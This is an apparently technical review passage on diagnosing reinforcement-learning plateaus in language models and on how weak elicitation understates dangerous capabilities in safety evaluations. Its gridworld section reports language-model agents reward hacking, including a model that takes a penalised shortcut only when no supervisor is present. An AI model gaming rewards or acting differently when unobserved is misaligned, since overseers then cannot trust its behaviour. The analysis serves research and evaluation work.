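The last column uses LPC-MCTS for the models trained with it and standard MCTS for the others. Training the smaller model with LPC-MCTS raised the score of the policy alone by 2.0 points over DAPO, and adding search at test time raised the score by another 12.5. Part of the second gain may come simply from voting, because the search had no answer key at test time and rewarded answers that agreed with the majority.

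The policy never trained on the solutions to these test problems, so the 12.5 points don't show that it couldn't learn what search had found. To diagnose a plateau, a team needs the same comparison on training problems where search found a solution and the policy then trained on it.

### Partial solutions as starting points

If search takes too much compute or finds nothing, a team that already has a solution can give the model its opening. *POPE* does this with problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed in all of 128 attempts. For each problem, the researchers looked for the shortest opening of a known solution from which the model could succeed at least once. Half of the training prompts contained the opening, with an instruction to continue from it, and the other half contained only the problem. The model was not trained to reproduce the opening.

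Practice from a halfway point could help the model solve the full problem. Suppose the model reaches that point in 1% of attempts and finishes correctly from there 1% of the time. It then solves the whole problem about once in 10,000 attempts, and fewer than 0.1% of groups of eight attempts contain a success. If practice raises the success rate from the halfway point to 50%, the model solves the whole problem in 0.5% of attempts and about 4% of groups contain a success, so ordinary training has successful attempts to reinforce.

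All of these results are for the original problems, without an opening in the prompt:

| Training | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% |
| Imitating complete solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% |
| Imitating the openings plus the model's own correct endings | 5.1% | 24.5% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 13.6% | 32.9% |
| POPE | 15.5% | 42.5% |
| Ordinary, with 1,000 easy problems added | 2.2% | 25.1% |
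| POPE, with 1,000 easy problems added | 14.0% | 36.4% |

The untrained model solved 7.4% of the problems within 16 attempts, although the researchers had chosen problems that it had failed 128 times each. This fits the earlier bound, since 128 failures still allow a success rate of about 2%. Ordinary training without hints used those rare successes to reach 13.6%. The openings added only two more points at one attempt, but almost ten within 16 attempts. They mostly helped the model solve more problems at least occasionally, and did less to help it solve them reliably.

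The openings helped much more when the training set also contained easy problems. Adding 1,000 easy problems cut the ordinary run's one-attempt score from 13.6% to 2.2%, while POPE's score hardly changed. Part of the mixed run's apparent exploration problem was therefore interference from the easy problems, which the openings helped to overcome.

Judging the model by imitation alone would have underestimated what it could learn, as in the search-agent experiment by Zhai and colleagues. *POPE* also tried two ways of making the model's choices more random, an entropy bonus and a looser limit on updates. Both increased entropy sharply, but neither made noticeably more problems solvable than ordinary training did.

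The model could have memorised some answers, since these were training problems. But memorisation is probably not the whole explanation, because POPE also did better on the 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament. It scored 37.8% with one attempt per problem, compared with 31.0% for ordinary training on the same hard problems.

### Gains that depend on the hint

A model can also learn to use an opening without learning to solve problems without one. The researchers tested for this by changing one instruction. The standard instruction allowed the model to restate and revisit the steps it had been given, while the changed one required it to continue silently from the next step. With the changed instruction, the model did better than with the standard one when the prompt included the opening, but worse when it didn't.

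Their explanation is that a model which goes back over the given steps passes through states close to those it would reach by itself, so what it learns there carries over. The model that only continued from those steps had less practice with such states. Consistent with this, the solutions it wrote without hints no longer resembled those it wrote with hints.

A rising training score can therefore mislead if it includes attempts with hints. The team should track scores with and without hints separately, and count only an improvement without hints as breaking the plateau. If the score rises only with hints, the model can finish the solution but still can't start it. It may need more practice reaching the halfway point, or it may lack the idea needed for the opening.

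### Suggesting a strategy

Using the opening of a solution as a hint requires a solution, which nobody may have. In *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) instead use hints as short as the name of a theorem or technique, such as "generating functions". A small language model, GPT-4o mini, wrote two hints for each problem without having to solve it, and nobody checked whether they were useful. During training, each rollout got no hint half of the time and one of the two hints otherwise.

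The method, NudgeRL, splits the advantage into two parts so that successes with an easy hint don't get all the credit. One part compares a rollout's reward with the average for its hint, and the other compares that average with the overall average. Suppose three of four rollouts succeed with hint X and one of four succeeds with hint Y. If the second part has half the weight of the first, a success with Y gets an advantage of 0.625 and a success with X gets 0.375, before the final scaling. Equal weights would give both 0.5, as in GRPO. A further term in the update raises the probability of successful responses when the hint is missing from the prompt, which directly addresses dependence on hints.

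On five mathematics tests, a 4-billion-parameter model that started at 40.2% reached:

| Method | Rollouts per problem | Average score | Training compute (10¹⁸ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 8 | 45.4% | 0.34 |
| GRPO | 16 | 47.0% | 0.70 |
| GRPO | 32 | 48.7% | 1.42 |
| GRPO | 64 | 45.1% | 2.79 |
| NudgeRL | 8 | 48.9% | 0.49 |

NudgeRL matched the best GRPO run with about a third of the compute and a fifth of the tokens. Judging from the runs with more and less compute, GRPO would probably have scored about 46% with the same compute as NudgeRL, so the gain at equal compute is about three points. A team that had tried only larger groups might have seen GRPO's score stop improving at 32 rollouts and drop at 64, and decided that the model was at its limit.

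The hints might have helped by supplying knowledge or by making the rollouts more varied. Lee and colleagues favour the second explanation, because hints drawn at random from the list worked better than the ones ranked as most useful. But hints from GPT-4o mini also worked better than hints the model wrote for itself, so outside knowledge may have played a part.

### Easier versions of the same problem

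*Cog-DRIFT* (Chen, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) makes a problem easier by changing its format. Each problem starts as a choice between four answers, then becomes a choice between ten, then a question with part of the answer filled in, and finally the original open question. The model must write the answer in full at every level. A problem moves up a level once the model gets it right in at least half of its attempts.

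These formats give away part of the answer. If the answer is 21 and the prompt shows "2_", only ten answers are possible. With four options, a model that guesses at random gets at least one success in 90% of groups of eight attempts, so most all-fail groups disappear even if the model has learned nothing. A 4-billion-parameter model chose correctly among four options 33.8% of the time on problems it had failed in all 64 earlier attempts, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

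In a preliminary experiment, training on correct responses to the easier versions made 18.9% of the hard training problems solvable in their original form. Chen and colleagues contrast this with 1% to 4% for earlier methods. But the model had trained on these problems and could have remembered the answers. After the same kind of training with partly filled-in answers, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored only 4.3% on hard problems it had not seen, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored only 2.5%.

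The full method, with reinforcement learning and all four levels, did better, raising Qwen from zero to 10.1% and Llama from zero to 8.6% on those unseen problems. GRPO on the original format raised Qwen to 6.4% but left Llama at zero. The Llama result is the clearest evidence here that exploration was limiting a run, because the same algorithm improved Llama on unseen problems only when training included the easier formats.

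A team should check that a problem has a solution before searching harder for one, because many of the "unsolvable" problems were faulty. Of the 8,922 that the Qwen model never solved, GPT-5.4 judged about a third to be incomplete or unanswerable. Some referred to missing figures. One asked for a number whose square root equals its cube root, and its official answer was only 0, although 1 also works. The final set contained only the 958 problems for which GPT-5.4's most common answer in three tries matched the official one. This filter probably also removed some sound problems that GPT-5.4 couldn't solve, but Llama scored 32.2% on a standard mathematics test after training on the 958 and 24.2% after training on the full set.

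### Curricula with a few taught solutions

A curriculum orders training problems by difficulty. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* describes one that adapts as the model changes. The researchers sample up to 256 attempts at each problem and sort the problems into five bands by which attempt first succeeds. The two hardest bands are "frontier" problems, first solved between attempts 33 and 256, and "beyond" problems, which the model does not solve in 256 attempts.

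In each round, a stronger model first writes solutions to between 20 and 43 problems from these two bands. The model being trained learns to imitate them, then trains with GRPO on a range of bands with enough solvable problems to give a signal. Three rounds raised the average pass@256 of five models on three mathematics tests by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5.

The original models left 538 test problems unsolved, counting each model separately. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of those but failed 38 that they had solved before, leaving 350 unsolved. The original models might have solved some of the 226 with another 256 attempts, but that kind of luck should have helped ordinary RLVR about as much.

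It is much less clear what the models learned. Before the curriculum, one of the five, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, scored 0% on AIME 2024 with one attempt and 16.7% with 256. DeepSeek reported about 86% with one attempt when it released the model. This gap suggests that the evaluation cut off long answers or failed to parse them. If so, a model could gain a lot by learning to write shorter or better-formatted solutions.

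Even with a sound evaluation, the experiment couldn't separate exploration from knowledge. A few dozen solutions are too few to teach much mathematics, but they can teach a general habit, such as checking its work halfway through, which the stronger model was explicitly prompted to do. No comparison run used the model's own solutions to the same problems, or the stronger model's solutions to unrelated ones.

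### Separating exploration from added information

The more information a method in this section gives the model, the weaker its success is as evidence that exploration caused the plateau. Tree search with a checker adds only verdicts on the model's own attempts. A hint that names a technique adds a little more, an answer with some digits filled in adds part of the result, and a complete solution may contain facts and methods that the model would never have produced.

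For a frontier problem, the team can measure this directly by training two copies of the stalled model, one on the stronger model's solutions and the other on correct solutions that the stalled model found itself in a long search. Both copies get the same problems and the same number of examples. If the second copy improves as much as the first on new problems, the model already had the knowledge and only needed to find its own good attempts more often. If only the first improves, the stronger model's solutions added something, which could be new knowledge or a clearer style of reasoning.

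That comparison is impossible when the model never succeeds, but the length of the hint it needs is still informative. Suppose a known solution has eight steps, and the model always fails when given the first one or two but succeeds in 30% of attempts when given the first three. The third step is probably the one it fails to find, and it can do the rest. If it needs seven steps to succeed, the hint contains most of the solution, and the model may lack several of the skills involved. *POPE* predicts that hints may not be enough for problems that depend on missing knowledge, and that the model may have to train on the solution itself.

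Failed searches are harder to interpret than failed samples. The rule that n failures put the success rate below about 3/n assumes independent attempts, but attempts from a tree share their openings. If all six initial responses in a TreeRL tree begin with the same wrong idea, the other 24 will probably repeat it, so 30 failures may provide little more evidence than six. A search can also miss a solution because its value estimates lead it elsewhere or because it never branches at the crucial step.

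If search or a hint produces correct solutions but the policy still can't learn them, the team should check the training code and try more varied solutions before it tries a larger model, just as it would after a failed demonstration test.

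## Combining the tests into a diagnosis

A single test rarely settles the cause of a plateau, because most results fit more than one explanation, but a sequence of tests narrows the possibilities. Tests that need little time and compute should come first. After those, it helps to order the rest by how much outside information they give the model, starting with none. If the model solves a task through plain sampling, its success can't have come from knowledge supplied by a hint.

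### The order of tests

| Test | Cost | Outcome | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the curve, the noise and the reward | Some staff time, little compute | The score still rises with the logarithm of compute | A true plateau |
| | | Reward is high but real success is low | Nothing about exploration or capacity until someone fixes the reward |
| 2. Count successes per task in the training record | Almost nothing | Many groups contain a success | A shortage of successes on that task |
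| | | Few or none do | A large store of unused successes |
| 3. Sample up to 1,000 attempts per task from the frozen model | Moderate for short answers, very high for long agent tasks | At least one sound success | A model that can't solve the task at all |
| | | No success | Only success rates above about 0.3% |
| 4. Train copies on the same rollouts with different credit | A few short training runs, plus the work of estimating step-level credit | Only the copy with step-level credit improves | Capacity, and a lack of useful attempts |
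| | | No copy improves | Nothing by itself |
| 5. Use search, hints or easier versions | Moderate to high | After training, the model succeeds without help | Capacity |
| | | It succeeds only with the hint | An inability to finish from that point |
| 6. Train on demonstrations and test on variants | Little compute, but someone must supply solutions | The model solves the variants | Capacity |
| | | It doesn't | Only that one attempt at training |
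| 7. Train a larger model on the same solutions | High | Only the larger model learns | Faulty tasks and useless solutions |
| | | Neither model learns | Nothing by itself |

The first test covers the whole run, and the others apply to each stalled task separately. The credit test needs rollouts with some success or partial progress, so tasks without any skip it and go from the sampling test to the hint test. Once a test explains why a task stalled, that task needs no further tests.

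The expense of sampling can change the order of the tests. Sampling 1,000 attempts at each of 60 mathematics problems, at 4,000 tokens per attempt, takes 240 million tokens, about an eighth of what a training run of 1,000 steps would generate with 512 rollouts of the same length per step. For long agent tasks at $20 per attempt, the same test would cost $1.2 million, so a team training on such tasks should probably move on to hints and demonstrations early.

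For the reward check, *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple rule from experiments in which language models wrote extra rewards for agents in small grid puzzles. An average reward above 0.5 when the agent finishes the task less than 20% of the time suggests that it is collecting bonuses without finishing. If the average reward is below 0.1 and the agent finishes less than 10% of the time, the bonuses are probably too weak to guide it. The thresholds depend on the scale of the reward, and the rule gave false alarms in running tasks, which have no clear point of success. But a high reward with little real success is a warning sign in almost any setting.

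### Language models in gridworlds

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tests more remedies on one set of plateaus than most studies do. It uses puzzles from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017), which were designed for older kinds of agent. In some of these puzzles, the reward the agent receives (the observed reward) differs from a score that measures what the designers wanted (the hidden reward).

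They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, using GRPO with groups of four rollouts and at most 50 steps per rollout. The models saw the grid as text, and the prompt didn't mention the goal. There were four environments:

- In Boat Race, the agent earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. The designers want it to complete laps, but it can also step back and forth on one arrow tile.
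- In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut to the goal crosses a tile that costs 30 points if a supervisor is present, which happens in half of the episodes. The hidden reward subtracts the 30 points whether or not the supervisor is there.
- In Island Navigation, the agent must walk to a goal without entering the water, which ends the episode. Observed and hidden reward are the same.
- In Distributional Shift, the agent must get past lava whose position changes between training and testing. Observed and hidden reward are again the same.

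Before training, all four models scored near the minimum in every environment. Training worked well in Distributional Shift, but in Boat Race every model learned to step back and forth. The observed reward of the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models levelled off at about 22, while their hidden reward ended near 0, compared with a maximum near 50 for completing laps. The 14-billion-parameter run stopped before it had fully converged. In Island Navigation, the three smaller models walked into the water, apparently mistaking it for the goal. Every step loses a point, so a quick death scored better than wandering. One of the three 14-billion-parameter runs reached the goal and scored about 45, close to the maximum.

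The two researchers then tested several explanations:

| Change | Where they tried it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model size, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters | All four environments | The Boat Race exploit at every size, and one success in Island Navigation |
| Step-level credit (GiGPO) | Absent Supervisor and Island Navigation | The same final behaviour |
| Prompts that encourage exploration | Absent Supervisor | More exploration at first, then the same shortcut |
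| A history of 10 steps instead of 2 | Absent Supervisor | The same shortcut |
| Entropy bonus | All four environments | No help at a weight of 0.01, incoherent output at 0.1 |

They conclude that the models fail at exploration. On their account, a language model reads the grid well enough to head straight for the nearest reward, and settles on that strategy before discovering a better one.

### Whether exploration was the problem

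This conclusion makes sense only if the missing behaviour would have earned more reward. In Boat Race it wouldn't have, because stepping back and forth earns the same reward as driving around the track, according to Leike and colleagues.

The negative scores of weak agents imply a penalty of 1 point per step. An agent enters an arrow tile on every second step whether it drives laps or steps back and forth, so in 50 steps it can earn at most 25 × 3 − 50 = 25 points. An observed reward of 22 is 3 points, or one arrow tile, below that ceiling. The maximum observed reward of about 50 that Çağatan and Zhao list fits the 100-step episodes of the original puzzle rather than these 50-step ones. They also tested a 235-billion-parameter model that drove laps without any training on the task. Its hidden reward was 48.4, but its observed reward was only 24.1.

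Suppose a group of four rollouts contained one that drove laps perfectly and three that stepped back and forth perfectly. All four would earn 25, so GRPO would give each an advantage of zero. Finding the laps would not have been enough for the model to learn them, because they earn no more than stepping back and forth. The model was already earning almost the maximum reward available in training. The Boat Race plateau therefore belongs under the first test in the table, as a faulty reward.

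Absent Supervisor has a similar problem. When the supervisor is absent, the shortcut earns more than the long way round because it takes fewer steps, so even an agent that had explored the long way would learn to take the shortcut. The scores suggest that the largest model had found the long way. Two of the three 7-billion-parameter runs had an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden reward of about 10, compared with about 40 and 25 for the 14-billion-parameter model. The gap of 15 in both cases is consistent with taking the shortcut in every unsupervised episode, since half of the 30-point penalty is 15. The rise in observed reward from 25 to 40 is consistent with avoiding the shortcut in every supervised episode. On this reading, the largest model took the long way only when supervised, which is the best policy under the observed reward. The figures are approximate and the largest run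 was unfinished, but they are hard to reconcile with the model never having discovered the safe path.

The older agents are also evidence against the proposed mechanism. Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms with small networks that had no language ability, and both learned the Boat Race and Absent Supervisor exploits. So a language model's skill at reading grids can't be necessary for this failure.

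Exploration is a much better explanation in Island Navigation, where reaching the goal does earn the most reward. The three largest runs had the same capacity, so capacity can't explain why one succeeded and two failed. It is still unclear whether the 7-billion-parameter model could learn the route. The 2017 agents learned it with two hidden layers of 100 units each, though they received the grid as numbers and didn't have to read text.

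Çağatan and Zhao did not train any model on demonstrations of the missing behaviour, though this would have been easy because a few correct routes are enough. In Island Navigation, a team could train the 7-billion-parameter model on routes to the goal and then continue with GRPO. If the model kept reaching the goal, its earlier plateau came from exploration. In Boat Race, it would be more useful to restart training with the hidden reward in place of the observed one. If the model then learned to drive laps, the original reward was the cause. If it still stepped back and forth, exploration would be a serious candidate after all.

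### When model size gets the blame

In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, which also covers the search agent whose entropy collapsed, Verma (2026) attributes a plateau on a harder task to a different cause. The plateau occurred in an attempt to train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which an agent must fix a real bug in an open-source code repository and pass the repository's tests.

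Verma trained a model with GRPO on about 280 bugs. In the first run, the model's outputs shrank to about four tokens within 30 steps. After five rounds of changes, the sixth run stayed stable for 146 steps, but the average reward was flat at about 0.18 and only about 5% of rollouts passed any test. The project had used about 1.5 billion tokens by the time it reached this plateau.

The book ranks six causes. The most serious is that the model was rarely rewarded for a real fix. The book ranks the model's capacity next, along with extra rewards for activity, such as running commands, whether or not it helped repair the bug. The small number of bugs, the single reward per episode and the lack of checks along the way rank lower. A later chapter argues that bugs spanning a whole repository are mostly beyond a model of this size, and that reinforcement learning can't raise that limit. But it also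 makes the narrower claim that with this setup, this reward and so few bugs, the model doesn't succeed often enough for reinforcement learning to get started.

The narrower claim is a diagnosis of exploration, and the 5% figure is consistent with it. The broader claim about capacity needed tests that Verma didn't run, such as training this model on correct fixes to see whether it could learn them. Verma recommends having a stronger model guide the smaller one token by token, but tried this only on school mathematics, where the smaller model was already nearly as good as the stronger one. The evidence that reinforcement learning can't raise the limit also comes from mathematics. Given 64 attempts at each of 30 problems, the original model solved 20 and the trained one 19.

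Other teams have trained models of the same size or smaller on correct fixes. In *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model to imitate a 480-billion-parameter model. The smaller model then solved 60.8% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bugs that people had checked for quality. A 7-billion-parameter version solved 52.7%. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) reports 38.9% for a 4-billion-parameter model trained on solutions and then with reinforcement learning.

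These models show that 14 billion parameters are enough for the behaviour, so size alone is a poor explanation for the plateau. They don't show that Verma's model could have found the fixes by exploring, because they had different starting weights, data and tools, and the larger model's solutions may have supplied a lot of knowledge.

The setup may also have caused the plateau. The sixth run allowed at most 10 turns per attempt, while most of Ludwig and colleagues' demonstrations took between 20 and 60 turns when the teacher could run code. Their comparison also includes an untrained Qwen3 model the same size as Verma's, which solved 17.3% of the bugs with a different set of tools. The two sets of bugs may differ in difficulty, but a team in Verma's position should raise the turn limit before concluding anything about capacity.

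This is one practitioner's account of a few runs on a small budget, so it can't settle what models of this size can learn. Its detail is still useful because few teams publish their failed runs.

### Sixty unsolved tasks

The 5% average in Verma's run could mean that the model solves each of the 280 bugs one time in 20, or that it always solves 14 of them and never solves the other 266. These two cases need different remedies.

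Suppose a team trains a model on 200 tasks. It ends up solving 140 of them reliably and 60 almost never, so its average score is stuck at about 70%. The team works through the 60 tasks in order:

| Tasks | What first produced a solution | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1,000 samples | Successes are too rare, or the model doesn't learn from them | Look at the success rate of each task |
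| 20 | A hint | The model can finish the solution but rarely starts it | Train with hints and score without them |
| 10 | Training on demonstrations | The model can learn the method but didn't find it, perhaps because it lacked some knowledge | Add demonstrations or more pretraining |
| 5 | Nothing | Too little capacity, faulty tasks or failed training | Check the tasks, then try a larger model |

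The first group should be split further. Suppose the model solves 10 of the 25 tasks in at least 5% of attempts and the other 15 in fewer than 1%. On the first 10 tasks, at least a third of groups of eight rollouts contain a success, so the team should look for a problem with credit assignment or optimisation. On the other 15, fewer than 8% of groups do, so the obvious remedy is more rollouts.

Another run could plateau at 70% with the same flat curve but have 40 of its 60 unsolved tasks in the last group. A larger model might be worthwhile for that team. For the first team, only five tasks might need the extra capacity, and solving all five would raise the average by 2.5 points. If a larger model raised it by 10 points, most of the improvement would have to come from tasks that the smaller model could already solve or learn.

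The boundaries between the groups are uncertain. A task that the model solves on average once in 1,000 attempts has a 37% chance of showing no success in 1,000 samples, so some of the tasks that needed a hint probably belong in the first group. Verifier errors can misplace tasks in the other direction. If the verifier wrongly accepts one bad answer in 10,000, about six of every 60 tasks that the model can't solve will appear solved after 1,000 samples each.

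It should also measure again after each remedy. Training on the first 25 tasks may teach the model something that helps it start solving the next 20 without hints, and providing hints on all of them would then be wasteful. Learning the new tasks can also make the model worse at some of the 140 it had already solved.

### Mistakes that spoil a diagnosis

The most common mistake is to change two things at once. Wang, Tang and colleagues describe a case from their own experiments. In one grid puzzle, agents succeeded 31% of the time when a language model wrote the reward in a single try, and 87% when it revised the reward after short test runs. The revising model had also received a list of typical mistakes in reward design, so the difference could not be attributed to the revisions alone. When the team gave both versions the same guidance, the benefit of revising varied with the task and the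 model, and none of six comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

Verma recommends changing one thing per run, but the runs don't always follow this rule. The sixth differed from the fifth in the learning rate and its schedule, the strength of two controls on the updates, and the turn limit. It was more stable, but that comparison doesn't show which change was responsible. A team that can't do a separate run for every change can start from the version that works and reverse the changes one at a time, beginning with the one it suspects most.

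A single failed remedy or demonstration test does not prove a capacity limit. In the gridworlds, the entropy bonus had no useful effect at one weight and ruined the output at ten times that weight. Those results are weak evidence about the weights in between and even weaker evidence about other ways to explore. Before blaming capacity, a team should see the failure persist across several reasonable attempts and a larger model succeed on the same data.

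A successful remedy can also suggest the wrong cause, because many remedies, such as larger models and step-level rewards, act on more than one cause. Verma's mathematics experiments show that evidence from an easier or unrelated task can't replace a test on the tasks that stalled.

Relying on a single run also risks a wrong diagnosis. In Island Navigation, a team that trained only one 14-billion-parameter model would have had a one-in-three chance of concluding that a larger model solves the problem, and would otherwise have concluded that it doesn't.

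## How weak elicitation hides dangerous capabilities

Misreading a training plateau usually wastes a team's time and compute. The same mistake in a safety test can lead a company to underestimate how dangerous a model is and release it.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could give someone serious help with something like a cyberattack or a biological weapon. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) explains that such assessments help to decide whether a risk has crossed a threshold that requires action, such as extra safeguards. If the score understates what the model can do, the developer may leave out necessary safeguards.

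A model that passes one of these tests has the ability, but a model that fails might have passed with different prompts, better tools or more attempts, so a low score is a lower bound on what the model can do. Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to get a model to show its full ability, and the elicitation gap is the difference between what an evaluation measured and what the same model does when better elicited. If a model solves 10% of the tasks in an evaluation and 45% once someone gives it better tools, the gap is 35 percentage points.

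### What each diagnosis means for a low score

The tests for a training plateau also help to show how much comfort to take from a low score.

| What further tests find | What could raise the score | How reassuring the low score is |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts run out of tokens, turns or memory | A larger budget or a better setup | Hardly at all |
| The model succeeds, but rarely | More attempts, hints or reinforcement learning | Only against someone who can make few attempts |
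| The model fails by itself but learns from correct solutions | Training by someone who has solutions | Only against someone who can't train the model or has no solutions |
| The model fails after several kinds of training on correct solutions, and a larger model learns from them | A larger or better-pretrained model | Fairly reassuring for this model |

The last row describes a well-supported capacity limit, which few evaluations are thorough enough to establish. Such a limit applies only to the model with the tools it had during testing. The linear XOR agent can never learn its rule, but it would act perfectly if it had a tool that reported whether exactly one switch was on.

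Some evaluators use reinforcement learning to elicit dangerous capabilities. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) argues that prompts alone may not bring out the worst a model can do, so a developer can make a stronger case that the model is safe if an ability fails to appear even after reinforcement learning. But an elicitation run can plateau for the same reasons as any other run. Suppose the model succeeds at a dangerous task in 0.1% of attempts, and the evaluator trains it on 1,000 groups of eight rollouts. Only about eight groups will contain a success, so the model may learn almost nothing and the average score will look like zero throughout. An evaluator who looks only at the flat curve will conclude that the model can't do the task, even though the logs contain about eight successes.

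### A gap that came from memory

One of the largest recent gaps comes from a harmless test, ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goal the player must work out by exploring. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for one model with two setups. The standard setup, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The adapted setup also keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

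| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

At low effort, the setup made a difference of 80 points. The adapted runs also cost less at every level of effort (about $17,000 instead of $26,000 at the maximum), so higher spending does not explain the gap, which came mostly from letting the model keep track of what it had already worked out. A summary of past moves had a similar effect on GPT-4.1 in the grid experiments by Park and colleagues.

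GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in November 2026, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8% in the official setup, which discarded its reasoning after each action. OpenAI points out in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* that it trains and deploys its models with their reasoning retained. ARC Prize answers that a shared setup makes comparisons between companies fair. Both arguments are reasonable, because ranking models requires the same conditions for all of them, while judging danger requires the conditions that a capable user would choose, which here means the adapted setup.

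### Gaps that come from small budgets

An agent needs tokens to plan, act, check its work and recover from mistakes, and most evaluations stop it after a fixed number. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much those limits matter. The team, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), gave models much larger budgets, summarised the history when it grew too long and let the models submit answers repeatedly. These are the average gains from raising the budget beyond the usual one:

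| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

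The two software benchmarks gained little because their usual budgets were already large. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, where the comparison starts from only 1 million tokens, software scores rose by about 25%. HealthBench scores hardly rose even with a budget 600 times as large, so the token budget did not limit them.

The clearest gains for safety testing came in cybersecurity. On 71 tasks in which an agent must break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues counted a curve as still rising if

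(score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀(2)

was at least 1 percentage point, which is the gain that a tenfold increase in budget would bring at the same rate. This measure is noisy for small benchmarks. FrontierMath had only 12 tasks with five attempts each, so a single late success adds 5.5 points to the estimate and can turn a plateau into a rising curve.

A flat curve was also ambiguous on The Last Ones, a longer test in which an agent works through 32 steps of a simulated attack. Two models levelled off before the limit. McFadyen and colleagues think Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off because it had run out of ability, while Claude Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

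A fixed token budget hides the hardest abilities first. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI also estimated that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models complete cybersecurity tasks about 2 hours long 80% of the time. With 50 million tokens, that length rises to about 14 hours. The larger budget also made progress over the past year look about 60% faster, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens. AISI and the security company Irregular found the same difference between older and newer models in joint tests, so a limit that was adequate for last year's model may be too low for this year's.

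AISI kept its limit of 2.5 million tokens in its regular measurements of progress even though it knew the limit lowered scores. AISI explains that without the limit, the models succeeded too often to calculate how long a task they could handle. The limit is sensible for tracking a trend, but anyone who uses the results to estimate what a well-funded attacker could do will underestimate the risk.

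MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that using more tokens brought diminishing returns and eventually a plateau in every period it studied. It estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as many tokens to match the original. An evaluator can therefore hope to find a token budget beyond which the score barely moves. A null result at that budget is much stronger evidence that the model lacks the capability than a null result at an arbitrary limit.

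### What published tests leave out

Many published evaluations don't give enough detail to tell whether elicitation was weak. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. Only 18.4% of the papers available in full gave the date of the test. Of those that tested reasoning models, 21.2% reported whether reasoning was switched on. Yet about half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general.

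The audit also measured how far the tested models scored below the best available at the time, on an index where GPT-5 scores 150. The median shortfall was 10.45 points, compared with 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. For the 746 papers with a stated test date and a score for the tested model, the median was only 3.52 points, so missing dates or differences between the groups may account for much of the larger figure. Either way, the shortfall comes from testing older or smaller models and is separate from the elicitation gap of any one model.

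The two problems compound, and so do small weaknesses in elicitation. If nine choices, such as the prompt, the tools and the reasoning setting, each preserve 90% of a model's performance, together they preserve only 0.9⁹, or 39%. This assumes the choices act independently, which they probably don't. According to Gringras and Salahshoor, 2024 work by the evaluator METR showed that, on certain agent tasks, differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests they audited, so they can't say how many reported failures would have become successes.

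### A success rate of 0.5%

Even a good setup can miss an ability that appears rarely. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 0.5% of attempts, and the attempts are independent.

| Attempts | Chance of no success | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 5% |
| 100 | 61% | 39% |
| 300 | 22% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 99.3% |

An evaluator who makes 100 attempts will most likely see no successes, even though someone who makes 1,000 attempts with the same model will almost certainly succeed. A hundred failures rule out only success rates above about 3%, so it would be a mistake to assume that the evaluator's result also holds for a person who can try ten times as often.

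It takes a lot of sampling to cover such a person. Suppose the evaluator wants to be 95% confident that an actor with K attempts has at most a 10% chance of succeeding. The largest acceptable success rate p satisfies (1 − p)^K = 0.9. To rule out anything higher, the evaluator needs n failures in a row, where (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms and dividing gives

n / K = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9) ≈ 28

The evaluator therefore needs about 28 times as many attempts as the actor, or 28,000 if the actor can make 1,000. Running that many attempts is usually too expensive for long agent tasks.

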